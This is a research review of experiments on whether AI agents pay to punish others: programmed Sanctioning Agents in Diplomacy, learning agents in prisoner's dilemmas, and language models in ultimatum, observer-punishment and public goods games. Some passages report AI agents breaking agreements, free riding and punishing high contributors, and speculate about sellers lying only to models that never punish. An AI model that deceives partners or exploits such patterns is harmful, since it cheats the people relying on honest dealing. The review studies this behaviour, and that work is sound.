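A Sanctioning Agent will reduce its own chance of winning to punish an agent that breaks an agreement. With α set to 1, it will give up one percentage point if doing so takes more than one from the breaker. That is a greater willingness to sacrifice than anyone has in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution. The agent will also punish a breaker when it is already ahead, which an inequity-averse person would not do. It reacts to the breach itself, regardless of how much harm the breach did.

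Sanctioning Agents play exactly like ordinary negotiators while everyone keeps their agreements, so sanctioning harms nobody. The harm grows with the number of players who break agreements, because the agent subtracts each breaker's chance of winning from its own score. After several breaches, its own chance of winning is only a small part of what it is trying to achieve.

A program designed only to win the current game would not give up part of its chance of winning to punish a broken agreement. In the earlier example, it would make the ordinary move and keep its 20% chance of winning. Punishing would not get it better treatment from the breaker, because the two will make no more agreements in that game and the agents don't carry a reputation from one game to the next. The other players do benefit from the punishment. In the example, the attack makes the breaker lose 10 points and the punisher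 lose 3, and the other five players gain all 13. Each player would therefore do better to let someone else do the punishing, which economists call the *second-order free rider problem*.

Kramár and colleagues programmed the inclination to punish into the agents rather than letting them choose it. This committed the agents in advance, although the Learned Deviator adapted to the commitment through experience, not by reading the code. The researchers also examined what might happen if the punishers could change their behaviour. They concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent could gain a little by breaking agreements itself. As more agents did so, punishing would set the punishers back more, and some might stop. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, reputation systems or something like a court could help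 prevent this decline.

### Programs that choose whether to punish

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) gave learning programs that choice. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents exchanged no messages, so the experiment tests punishment of selfish behaviour, not of lies or broken promises.

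After each round, the agents decided whether to punish. Depending on the version, they could punish their own partner, a player from another pair, or both. Each agent learned from its own rewards, using separate neural networks to play the game and to decide on punishment. The researchers ran each version 20 times, with 2,000 ten-round episodes per run.

Punishing cost an agent 10 points and took 3 from its target. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a reward, which the researchers set at either 7 or 12 points:

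| | Reward of 7 | Reward of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Punisher's net result from punishing a defector | −3 | +2 |
| Punisher's result from punishing a cooperator | −10 | −10 |
| Did agents learn to punish defectors? | No | Yes |
| Did the population learn to cooperate? | No | Yes |

In every version, the agents learned to punish defectors and to cooperate when punishing made a profit. When it had a net cost, they did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed. A profitable punishment is not a costly sanction, however, and neither were the escrow challenges described earlier.

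The unprofitable version was a demanding test, because an agent had to give up 3 points to take 3 from a defector, a much worse rate than in the earlier example of the dishonest seller. An agent with the Sanctioning Agents' objective and α set to 1 would have been indifferent at this one-for-one rate. Dasgupta and Musolesi's result therefore doesn't show that learners would reject a sanction that required giving up far fewer points.

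The agents didn't learn to punish when it left them worse off overall, even though each had a public reputation score. An agent's score rose by 2 when it punished a defector and by 1 when it cooperated. It fell by 3 when the agent punished a cooperator and by 1 when it defected. In half of the versions, agents could use these scores to choose their partners, so punishing defectors might have made an agent more popular.

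When agents could punish only their own partners, they probably failed to learn costly punishment partly because they could observe so little. An agent deciding whether to cooperate saw only its own last move and its partner's. It could not tell whether its partner was a punisher, so it could not treat punishers better than anyone else. Punishment could still teach agents to defect less, but everyone who later played with them shared the benefit. Agents in the other versions saw their partner's reputation when choosing a move and still didn't learn costly punishment, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

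Even when punishing defectors increased the punisher's reward, agents that could punish only their partners often punished cooperators in roughly the first 140 episodes. This discouraged cooperation and reduced everyone's rewards. With many defectors to practise on, the agents gradually learned to punish only defectors. Cooperation rose sharply at about episode 350, and by episode 475 punishment had become rare because few defectors were left. Cooperation then levelled off below the level reached in the other versions. Where agents also could not choose their partners, cooperation later rose and fell slightly, because some agents defected when punishment declined, which made punishing rewarding again.

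With third-party punishment, agents cooperated sooner and more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared too quickly for every agent to learn whom to punish. Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and earned the least in total, because they had twice as many opportunities to waste points on punishment. Total earnings were highest when agents could punish only their own partners and could also choose those partners.

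The 12-point reward also depends on an authority that knows who defected and gives the reward only for punishing defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare this arrangement with legal systems that let private citizens enforce the law and keep some of the offender's property. To do the same for lies, the authority would need to establish what the sender knew, which is much harder than observing a move in the prisoner's dilemma.

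Later work has tried to reduce how much reward learning programs lose by punishing, so that they keep doing it. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) set the severity of punishment according to the seriousness of the defection and a probability of punishing that changes over time. Another part of the program learns to recognise defection from the game's rewards. They report less wasted punishment and significantly better results than existing methods in several games. The failure of Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents therefore does not reflect a general limit on learning programs. But Tang and colleagues build a punishment mechanism into the agents and let them learn how to use it, so their result does not show that a program trained only to maximize its own reward would start giving up reward to punish others.

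## Whether language models pay to punish a partner

Kramár and colleagues programmed an inclination to punish into their Diplomacy agents, and Dasgupta and Musolesi's learning programs punished only when doing so benefited them. A language model that has just received a prompt fits neither description, so only an experiment can show whether it will give up points to punish a player who lied to it.

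Researchers have measured how often language models lie and how readily they pay to punish selfish players, but no published experiment seems to have let a deceived model pay to punish the sender. Researchers could easily adapt the letter game to test this by replacing the student receivers with language models and comparing how often the models punish after believing a lie and after disbelieving the truth.

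The closest evidence so far comes from four studies in which a model can give up points or money to reduce a selfish player's earnings. The players in these games keep too much, give too little or take from others, but they never make a false statement or break a promise. The studies can therefore show whether a model will give up anything to punish another player, but not whether it would do so in response to a lie.

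### A partner who gave nothing

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) contains the test closest to the deceived buyer's situation. Li and Shirado tell the model that it and a partner started with 100 points each, and that each could give the other 50 points, which would double on arrival. The model gave and the partner didn't, so the model now has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can do nothing or pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.

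Each point the model spends takes 5 from the partner, the same rate as in the earlier example of the dishonest seller. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the model's utility is 50 − 150α if it does nothing and 44 − 126α if it punishes, so a player should punish if α is above 0.25. Under their assumed distribution of α, 70% of people would punish.

Li and Shirado also tested the models as observers. One player gains 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50, and the model can again pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. They ran each game 100 times with each model. Some of the models were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

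| Model | Reasoning model? | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a player who took from someone else |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | No | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | Yes | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 79% | 100% |

Some language models pay to punish a partner, and others rarely do. Given the same wording, models punished a partner who gave nothing at rates ranging from 4% to 100%.

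In every model family Li and Shirado tested, the reasoning model punished its own partner less often. They conclude that reasoning weakens the enforcement of norms, but their results are mixed for observers, who could punish people for wronging others. DeepSeek-R1 punished more often as an observer than DeepSeek-V3 did. With extended thinking on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more often as an observer, even though it punished its own partner less. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and may have changed much else in between.

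The evidence that reasoning reduces generosity is stronger. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-shot public goods games when it answered immediately, but in 33% when the researchers made it write 15 steps of reasoning first. They didn't run the same test on punishment.

The models also lack the pattern seen in the human experiments, where people who punished lies were unusually honest themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma where gifts were also doubled, GPT-4o gave in 95 of 100 trials, yet it rarely punished a partner who gave nothing. DeepSeek-V3 gave in only 3 trials but punished in 90. The prompt for the punishment game stated that DeepSeek-V3 had given 50 points, which it probably would not have chosen to do. A model's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it will punish bad behaviour in others.

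Two details of the prompt make it harder to compare models with people. The prompt describes future interaction as uncertain, so a model might punish in the hope of better treatment later. Brandts and Charness ruled out that motive for their human punishers. The fine is also too small to deter a selfish partner, who saves 50 points by not giving and loses only 30. A model that declines to punish could be responding to either detail, not only to the fee.

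### Rejecting an unfair offer

Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is another way of paying to punish. Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. The average answer was 10 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 7 for o1, and 22 for DeepSeek-R1. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed values of α imply that people's minimums would also average about 22.

These answers don't predict what the models do when a partner gives nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept a minimum of about 9 points, with little variation between trials. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player with that minimum has an α of about 0.11, too low to pay the 6-point fee in the other game, but Gemini paid it every time. So researchers can't rely on a model's α from one game to predict its choices in another.

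Araujo and Uhlig studied the ultimatum game in more detail, varying the sum at stake and the kind of opponent. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), six models stated the lowest share they would accept of a sum between $10 and $10,000. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a human responder. The last four columns of this table follow from the paper's regression estimates for models playing for themselves. (Three of the estimates fall below zero, and the table gives them as 0.)

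| Model | Average over all conditions | AI offers a share of $10 | AI offers a share of $10,000 | Person offers a share of $10 | Person offers a share of $10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10% | 2% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 12% | 19% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 16% | 19% | 9% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36% | 23% | 0% | 69% | 40% |
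| Mistral (7B) | 47% | 46% | 50% | 47% | 49% |

GPT-5 mini behaves almost exactly like the selfish player of standard theory. It would accept nearly any offer, whatever the stake and whoever the proposer, so a proposer can make a low offer with little risk of rejection.

Most of the other models change their demands with the stake, but not all in the same direction. DeepSeek, Gemma and the small Llama demand a smaller share as the sum grows, which fits Rabin's view that fairness matters less when payoffs are large. The large Llama does the opposite when it faces another AI. It would accept 2% of $10 but insist on about half of $10,000. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the size of the stake has no effect on the share demanded.

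The models don't consistently treat other AI systems more leniently or more harshly than they treat people. DeepSeek and the small Llama demand more from a human proposer, and Gemma demands less. Their demands also depend on whose money is at stake. When the small Llama advises a person about an offer from an AI, it recommends holding out for half, whatever the sum. When it plays for itself against the same opponent, it would accept as little as 23% of $10 and almost none of $10,000. A company that had tested how such a model plays for itself could therefore badly misjudge how it would bargain for a customer.

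All of these figures are the minimum offers that models said they would accept, like answers under the strategy method, and no model had to reject a real offer. Nobody knows whether a model would become harsher after receiving an insulting offer, as the receivers in Berkeley seemed to. Apart from GPT-5 mini, the models in this study were also small enough to run on a laptop, so their results are weak evidence about larger commercial models.

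### Punishing on behalf of somebody else

In the table of punishment rates, GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials as an observer but in only 13% as the player who had lost points, although the fee and the fine were the same. Inequity aversion can't explain this difference. An observer who compares itself only with the taker should pay to punish if its α is above 0.25, which is also the threshold for a victim. If the observer also compares itself with the victim, its threshold is at least 0.4. A player inequity-averse enough to punish as an observer should therefore also punish as a victim.

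The wording may explain the difference. The observer reads that one player took points from another, while the victim reads only that its partner did not give. Taking may seem worse than failing to give, whoever is harmed. The researchers changed the role and the offence together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The distinction between offences would matter for lies, because a model might treat a deception either as theft or only as a failure to help.

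A much larger study of observers, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each of 60 rounds, the observer had 10 points and saw how one player had divided 30 points with another. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer could reduce the divider's earnings to zero for a fee of 0 to 9 points. Punishment did not change the other player's share, and every round involved a new pair, so punishing could not lead to better treatment later.

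The researchers created 1,017 agents from each model. Each agent's prompt described one of the human participants, including their age, gender and scores on tests of traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Every model punished more often than people did. The study reports the differences as odds ratios. If a person had a 20% chance of punishing in some round, these ratios would imply a chance of about 75% for o3-mini and about 92% for DeepSeek-R1.

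People punished more as the split became more unfair. The models reacted as if to a rule. They mostly accepted an even split, punished far more often at 16:14, and then punished at about the same high rate all the way to 20:10. (GPT-3.5 was the exception in its reported feelings, since it reported negative emotion even after even splits.)

Envy can't explain this jump. The observer has 10 points, so the other two players are ahead by 5 each at 15:15 and by 6 and 4 at 16:14, which is the same on average. The models seem to react to one player treating another unequally rather than to their own position.

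If a receiver like this punished any uneven deal as harshly as a fraud, a seller would gain little by telling the truth when the honest price favoured the seller. The experiment included no lies, so it can't show whether models would make this mistake.

The fee also had less effect on the models than on people. Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each decision, then estimated how much the fee changed its predictions. The estimated effect was −0.29 for people, −0.23 for o3-mini, −0.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.09 for DeepSeek-V3. It was +0.14 for GPT-3.5, which means that this model punished more when the fee was higher. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closest to people.

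The human participants had very little at stake, since a point was worth one hundredth of a yuan and even the highest fee cost them about one US cent. They still responded to the fee, and would presumably respond more if more money were at stake. The models had nothing to lose at any fee, which may be why some of them paid so readily. An agent that managed a real budget might be more careful, but only if its prompt or training gave it a reason to conserve that budget.

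### When the model has a character and an audience

GPT-4o also plays the observer in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), which tries to reproduce a human experiment from 2016. A player with $10 shares none of it with someone else, and the observer can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. The observer then plays a second game with a newcomer, who decides how much money to send the observer. This money triples, and the observer chooses how much to return.

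Every agent punished when it had no character to play. The researchers point out that people would vary more. They then gave the agents *personas*, short descriptions of a background and personality, and prompted them to think about what kind of person they were dealing with. With both changes, 64.8% of agents punished when the newcomer would hear about it and 48.9% when it would stay private.

These are all the punishment rates that the two studies report for GPT-4o:

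| GPT-4o's situation | Fee and fine | Punishment rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Its partner gave nothing | 6 and 30 points | 13% |
| It saw one player take from another | 6 and 30 points | 98% |
| It saw a player share nothing, no persona | $2 and $6 | 100% |
| The same, with a persona and an audience | $2 and $6 | 64.8% |
| The same, with a persona and no audience | $2 and $6 | 48.9% |

So the same model can act like a selfish player or punish relentlessly, depending on the prompt. The price of punishment doesn't explain this difference, since GPT-4o punished most often at the worse rate, where each dollar it spent took only three from the target.

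Cross and colleagues interpret the drop of 16 percentage points in private as punishment meant to build a reputation, and the remaining 48.9% as a sign of intrinsic moral motivation. This is a prediction about people that nobody has tested yet. It is hard to accept as a claim about GPT-4o, because the level of punishment depends on which personas the researchers wrote, and more selfish personas would presumably have punished less. The drop is more informative, since the personas were meant to stay the same and only the audience changed.

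Newcomers trusted punishers somewhat more, sending them 50% of their money on average, compared with 41% for observers who had not punished. If each newcomer had $10, like the player in the first game, the extra money would come to $2.70 after tripling. A punisher who returned 45% of what it received, as the non-punishers did, would keep about $1.50 of that, less than the $2 fee. Public punishment therefore still cost the agents money on average, even though it improved their reputation.

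The effect of punishing on reputation also depended on the prompt. When the researchers left out the instruction to consider the other player's character, newcomers trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally. In a market of agents without such an instruction, a buyer that punished liars might not earn more trust by doing so.

### Whether reported emotion causes the punishment

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people and models also reported their emotions in each round, after seeing the split and again after deciding. They rated how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, each from −100 to 100. The researchers argue that these emotions help cause the punishment in both people and models.

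Part of their evidence is a correlation. Among unfair splits, participants who reported more unpleasant emotions were more likely to punish, and the link was stronger in three of the four models than in people. To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran the same 60 rounds again without the emotion questions. Models and people then punished less. The last column of this table follows from the study's estimates:

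| | Correlation between pleasant emotion and punishing | Asking about emotion multiplied the odds of punishing by |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | −0.19 | about 2 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | about 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | about 170 |

This is good evidence that asking a model about its emotions makes it punish more, but much weaker evidence that the emotions cause the increase, because the researchers changed only the question.

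The order of the models in the table counts against their explanation. The more closely a model's reported emotions tracked its decisions, the less the question affected it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reported emotion drove the punishment. The question had by far the largest effect on GPT-3.5, whose reports were almost unrelated to whether it punished. Punishing also improved the reported mood of people and the other models, but not of GPT-3.5.

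Liu and colleagues could reply that reasoning models think about fairness and anger even when not asked to, so the question adds little for them. They find references to anger in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but four models are too few to show whether this reply is right.

A simpler explanation is that a language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including the question about emotions and the model's own reply. The question suggests that feelings are relevant to the decision. Once the model has written a strongly negative number, punishing is the more likely continuation, because angry people in human writing tend to retaliate. A model that had merely learned this association from its training text would also punish more after reporting anger, so the experiment does not rule out that possibility, although Liu and colleagues say it does.

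The researchers also had some human participants answer a maths question on the same kind of grid instead of reporting their emotions. These participants punished less than those who reported emotions, which shows that using the grid didn't cause the extra punishment. It leaves open whether people punished more because they felt more or because the question about emotions drew their attention to the injustice.

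A model can also punish without reporting much emotion. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) includes a response in which GPT-4o rated its emotion close to zero on both scales, then paid $5 to punish a player who had given another player $12. The model explained that fairness means an equal split and that punishment might encourage fairer behaviour in future rounds. A single response is weak evidence, and a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

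Researchers could test the emotional explanation more directly by editing the model's report. If they replaced a number indicating anger with one indicating calm and the model still punished, the number would not be the cause. They could also change the model's internal activity, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does for forgiveness. In one of its test games, a player takes $15 more than an equal share, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Changing whatever internal activity corresponds to anger would test Liu and colleagues' claim more fairly than adding or removing a question.

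A designer who only wants a more punitive receiver doesn't need to know the answer. Asking the model how it feels before it decides is easy and, for most of these models, very effective. But this can deter a seller from lying only if the seller knows the model will be asked.

### How artificial punishers differ from human ones

The human and artificial figures below come from different games, so only large differences are worth taking seriously.

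| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 47% after a believed lie in the letter game; 28% or 56% after a broken promise in Berkeley | From 4% to 100% against a partner who gave nothing, depending on the model |
| Spread between individuals | A third of the students in the letter game did most of the punishing | Copies of a model often agree; most variation comes from the model or the persona |
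| Response to a higher fee | Less punishment | A smaller reduction, or in GPT-3.5 an increase |
| Response to the prompt | Asking about emotion roughly doubled the odds of punishing | The same question multiplied the odds by between 2 and 170; personas halved GPT-4o's rate in private |

The difference in spread matters most for deterrence. A seller who faces human buyers meets some who punish and some who don't, and can't easily tell them apart. Copies of one model with one prompt are more like a single buyer who returns repeatedly. The seller has good reason to be honest if that model always punishes, but can lie safely if it never does. A seller with access to the model can find out which beforehand by running the same prompt a hundred times.

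In a market with several models, honesty could depend on which of them is popular. In the earlier example, with a fine of 10, 80% detection and no false alarms, at least half of buyers had to be willing to punish to keep sellers honest. The following estimates assume that models punish lies as often as they punish a partner who gives nothing, which nobody has shown. If half the buyers ran on GPT-4o and half on Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 57% would punish, and sellers would do better to tell the truth. If GPT-4o's share grew to two-thirds, only 42% would punish, and sellers would do better to lie. A developer's update could have the same effect overnight, faster than any human population changes, because it changes every copy of a model at once.

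A seller that can identify the buyer's model could do even better by lying only to models that don't punish lying. The market's average punishment rate would then not protect buyers who use those models.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is GPT-5 mini. Nobody seems to have published comparable tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which played the bread seller, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withheld final payments in the supply business. The older results don't support a confident guess about how either would behave, because even reasoning models differed. GPT-5 mini and o1 came close to the selfish player of standard theory, but in 79% of trials DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished a partner who gave nothing.

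## Peer sanctions in groups of language models

In Li and Shirado's test, some models paid a fee to punish their own partners. A model that punishes someone in a group also bears the whole fee, but everyone else shares the benefit.

Take the earlier public goods game, in which four players hold 10 coins each, the pot doubles and all four share it equally. Now add a second stage, in which players see what the others put in and can pay 1 coin to take 3 from any of them. Suppose three players put in everything, the fourth puts in nothing, and one of the three spends 2 coins on punishing the fourth:

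| | Free rider | Punisher | Each of the other two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody punishes | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| One contributor punishes | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Next round, if everyone contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The free rider gained 5 coins by keeping its money and lost 6 to the fine. If it expects the same fine in the next round, it will contribute, and each of the other three will earn 5 more coins. The punisher paid 2 coins for this, while the other two contributors benefit without paying. Punishing is therefore itself a contribution to the group, and it creates the same second-order free rider problem as in Diplomacy. If all three contributors wait for somebody else to punish, the free rider keeps its 25 coins.

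Many people pay to punish others, and this kept contributions high in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Several teams have now put groups of language models in the same position. In these games, the players punish each other. This report discusses punishment by a manager later.

### Groups that could choose to have sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which nearly everyone ended up in the group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot. The pot grew by 60% and the group's members shared it equally.

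Everyone also had 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the group with sanctions could spend them to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The copies couldn't send messages. Their labels changed every round, so a copy couldn't take revenge on a particular player.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
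|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | close to 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
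| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

All four models that answer without extended reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama matched the human average. The copies of o1-mini gradually left the group with sanctions and stopped contributing. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini stuck to roughly the same contribution whatever the others did, while o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting swung between cooperation and defection. (The last two had one run each because of their cost, and the others had five.)

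Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards choices that benefit the individual and hurt the group. The models' explanations fit this conclusion. In one, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, since the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation. But every reasoning model in the study came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could be responsible. Average contributions from o3-mini also rose with the amount of reasoning across its three settings, which is evidence against the conclusion, although free riding was most common at the high setting.

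### Rewards in place of punishment

People in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded, with 1.66 punishments for each reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence.

A simpler reason may be that a reward only moves a token from one player to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. A model that gave any weight to the group's total earnings would therefore prefer to reward. GPT-4o earned the most, about 48 tokens a round, although three other models contributed more.

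Rewards, however, are an expensive way to discourage free riding. If all seven copies are in one group, a copy gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. If each of the other six spent one punishment token on it, it would lose 18, more than it gained. If the copy believes this threat and contributes, nobody has to spend anything. Rewards could have the same effect only if each contributor received about 16 more tokens in rewards than a free rider did, in every round.

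A low ratio also doesn't mean that a model rarely punished. Since rewards leave total earnings unchanged, any shortfall in earnings must come from punishment. Given Llama's contributions, each copy would have earned about 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but it earned 46.8. That difference corresponds to roughly one punishment token per copy per round. A ratio of 0.06 then implies about 18 reward tokens, so the copies spent nearly their whole second-stage budget. By the same calculation, o3-mini at its high setting spent between two and three tokens a round on punishment. It earned 37 on average, less than the 40 that each copy would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

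These results don't show that sanctions made the models contribute, because the researchers never required the models to play without them. Models that tend to contribute may also tend to join a group that rewards contributors. A few single-run checks suggest that Llama didn't need the threat of punishment. It contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment took 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when the fee for the original punishment tripled. It contributed just as much when the researchers made the pot less productive, so its contributions look more like a fixed habit than a response to incentives.

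### Groups in which punishment is the only sanction

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment. The models were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four copies of a model played together for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every copy. In the version with punishment, a copy could assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, which wasn't told who had punished it. The game had no rewards, and copies couldn't switch groups.

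In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. For the models it did nothing of the kind:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed, all rounds | The same, first round only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
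| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

None of these models could have matched the human rise of 12 tokens, because all of them already contributed at least 8 of their 20 tokens without punishment. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round without punishment, and punishment stops that decline. The models' contributions tended to rise slightly without punishment. They still had room to rise further when punishment was added, but they fell at every size.

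The last two columns show whom the models punished. A positive number means that copies that contributed more received more punishment, a pattern economists call *antisocial punishment*. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a copy that contributed 10 more tokens than another received about 6 more points of punishment on average. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors, while the largest model punished low contributors, as people usually do.

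Some people punish antisocially out of revenge. Free riders fine the high contributors, whom they suspect of having fined them. Teo found no sign of this in the models. The punishment a copy received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the three antisocial models also punished high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The third, the 7-billion-parameter model, punished low contributors in the first round and reversed later, so Teo's description of a reflex present from the start doesn't fit it.

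Such a reflex could have other causes. The prompt lists how many tokens each of the other players put in, then asks for a number of points for each. A small model might simply match larger token counts with larger point values. Or it might be using the points to single out the most generous player, having no other way to do so. Teo tested neither possibility.

Teo tested whether the word "punishment" was responsible for the lower contributions by calling the same sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. No label consistently produced higher or lower contributions, and Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not its name, lowers contributions. The results support only part of this conclusion. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and label, final contributions were lower than without punishment, so the lack of any benefit doesn't depend on the word. But changing the label moved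 the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens, a difference about twice as large as the largest effect of punishment in the table. The wording therefore affects contributions, but the effect doesn't depend on how harsh the word sounds.

Teo cautions that the tendency to punish high contributors needs replication, because it changed direction between model sizes and shifted a good deal with the wording. Teo also notes that the software recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read a model's reply, so the models may have punished more than the data show. Teo expects this to have little effect on the measures of who received punishment, which is reasonable if unreadable replies were equally common whatever the others had contributed.

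A possibly more serious problem is that the contribution prompts Teo prints never mention the punishment stage. If the models saw nothing else, they decided how much to give without knowing that anyone could punish them, and could have learned of it only through lower earnings in later rounds. The experiment would then show how models react to unexplained losses rather than to the threat of punishment.

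Two other studies also found that punishment did little for cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished. This is only a correlation, and low contributions may have provoked the punishment. Without punishment, four of the models already gave at least 97% of their tokens in the final round, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions.

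*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a game modelled on Fehr and Gächter's in which 52% of punishments went to players who had given at least their group's average. That is roughly the share we would expect if the models chose targets at random. Players who had just been punished gave no more often in the next round than those who had not.

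The researchers then added a sentence to each player's prompt. One version, meant to produce negative reciprocity, described the player as willing to spend money to make a point. It raised the number of punishments per game from 6.7 to about 22. The average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens out of 20, but the share of decisions in which players gave anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. Another version, which instructed players to give about as much as they expected others to give, raised that share by 12 points, and punishment fell. So a designer can easily make models punish more, but in this game doing so was a poor way to get more of them to contribute.

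### Why the results differ

In all four studies, a model's contributions seem to depend mostly on the model and its instructions, and much less on whether others can punish it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* seems to show high cooperation alongside sanctions, while the other three studies seem to show sanctions failing. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because only Teo and Bin Tareaf compared the same models with and without punishment. Llama's contributions stayed steady when punishment was weaker and costlier, which fits Teo and Bin Tareaf's results quite well.

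Model size probably explains some of the bad targeting. Of Teo's models, only the largest clearly targeted low contributors, and Bin Tareaf's models were small. But size doesn't guarantee cooperation, as o1-preview shows.

Prompts had larger effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the sanctions before asking for a contribution and gave the models no goal. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free riding fell from 69% to 46% in a single run. When Liu, Shang and colleagues told their models to choose the option that left them the most money, the share of decisions with any contribution fell from 85% to about 6%, and punishment nearly disappeared. An agent that a company has told to maximize profit may therefore behave quite differently from the models in the table above.

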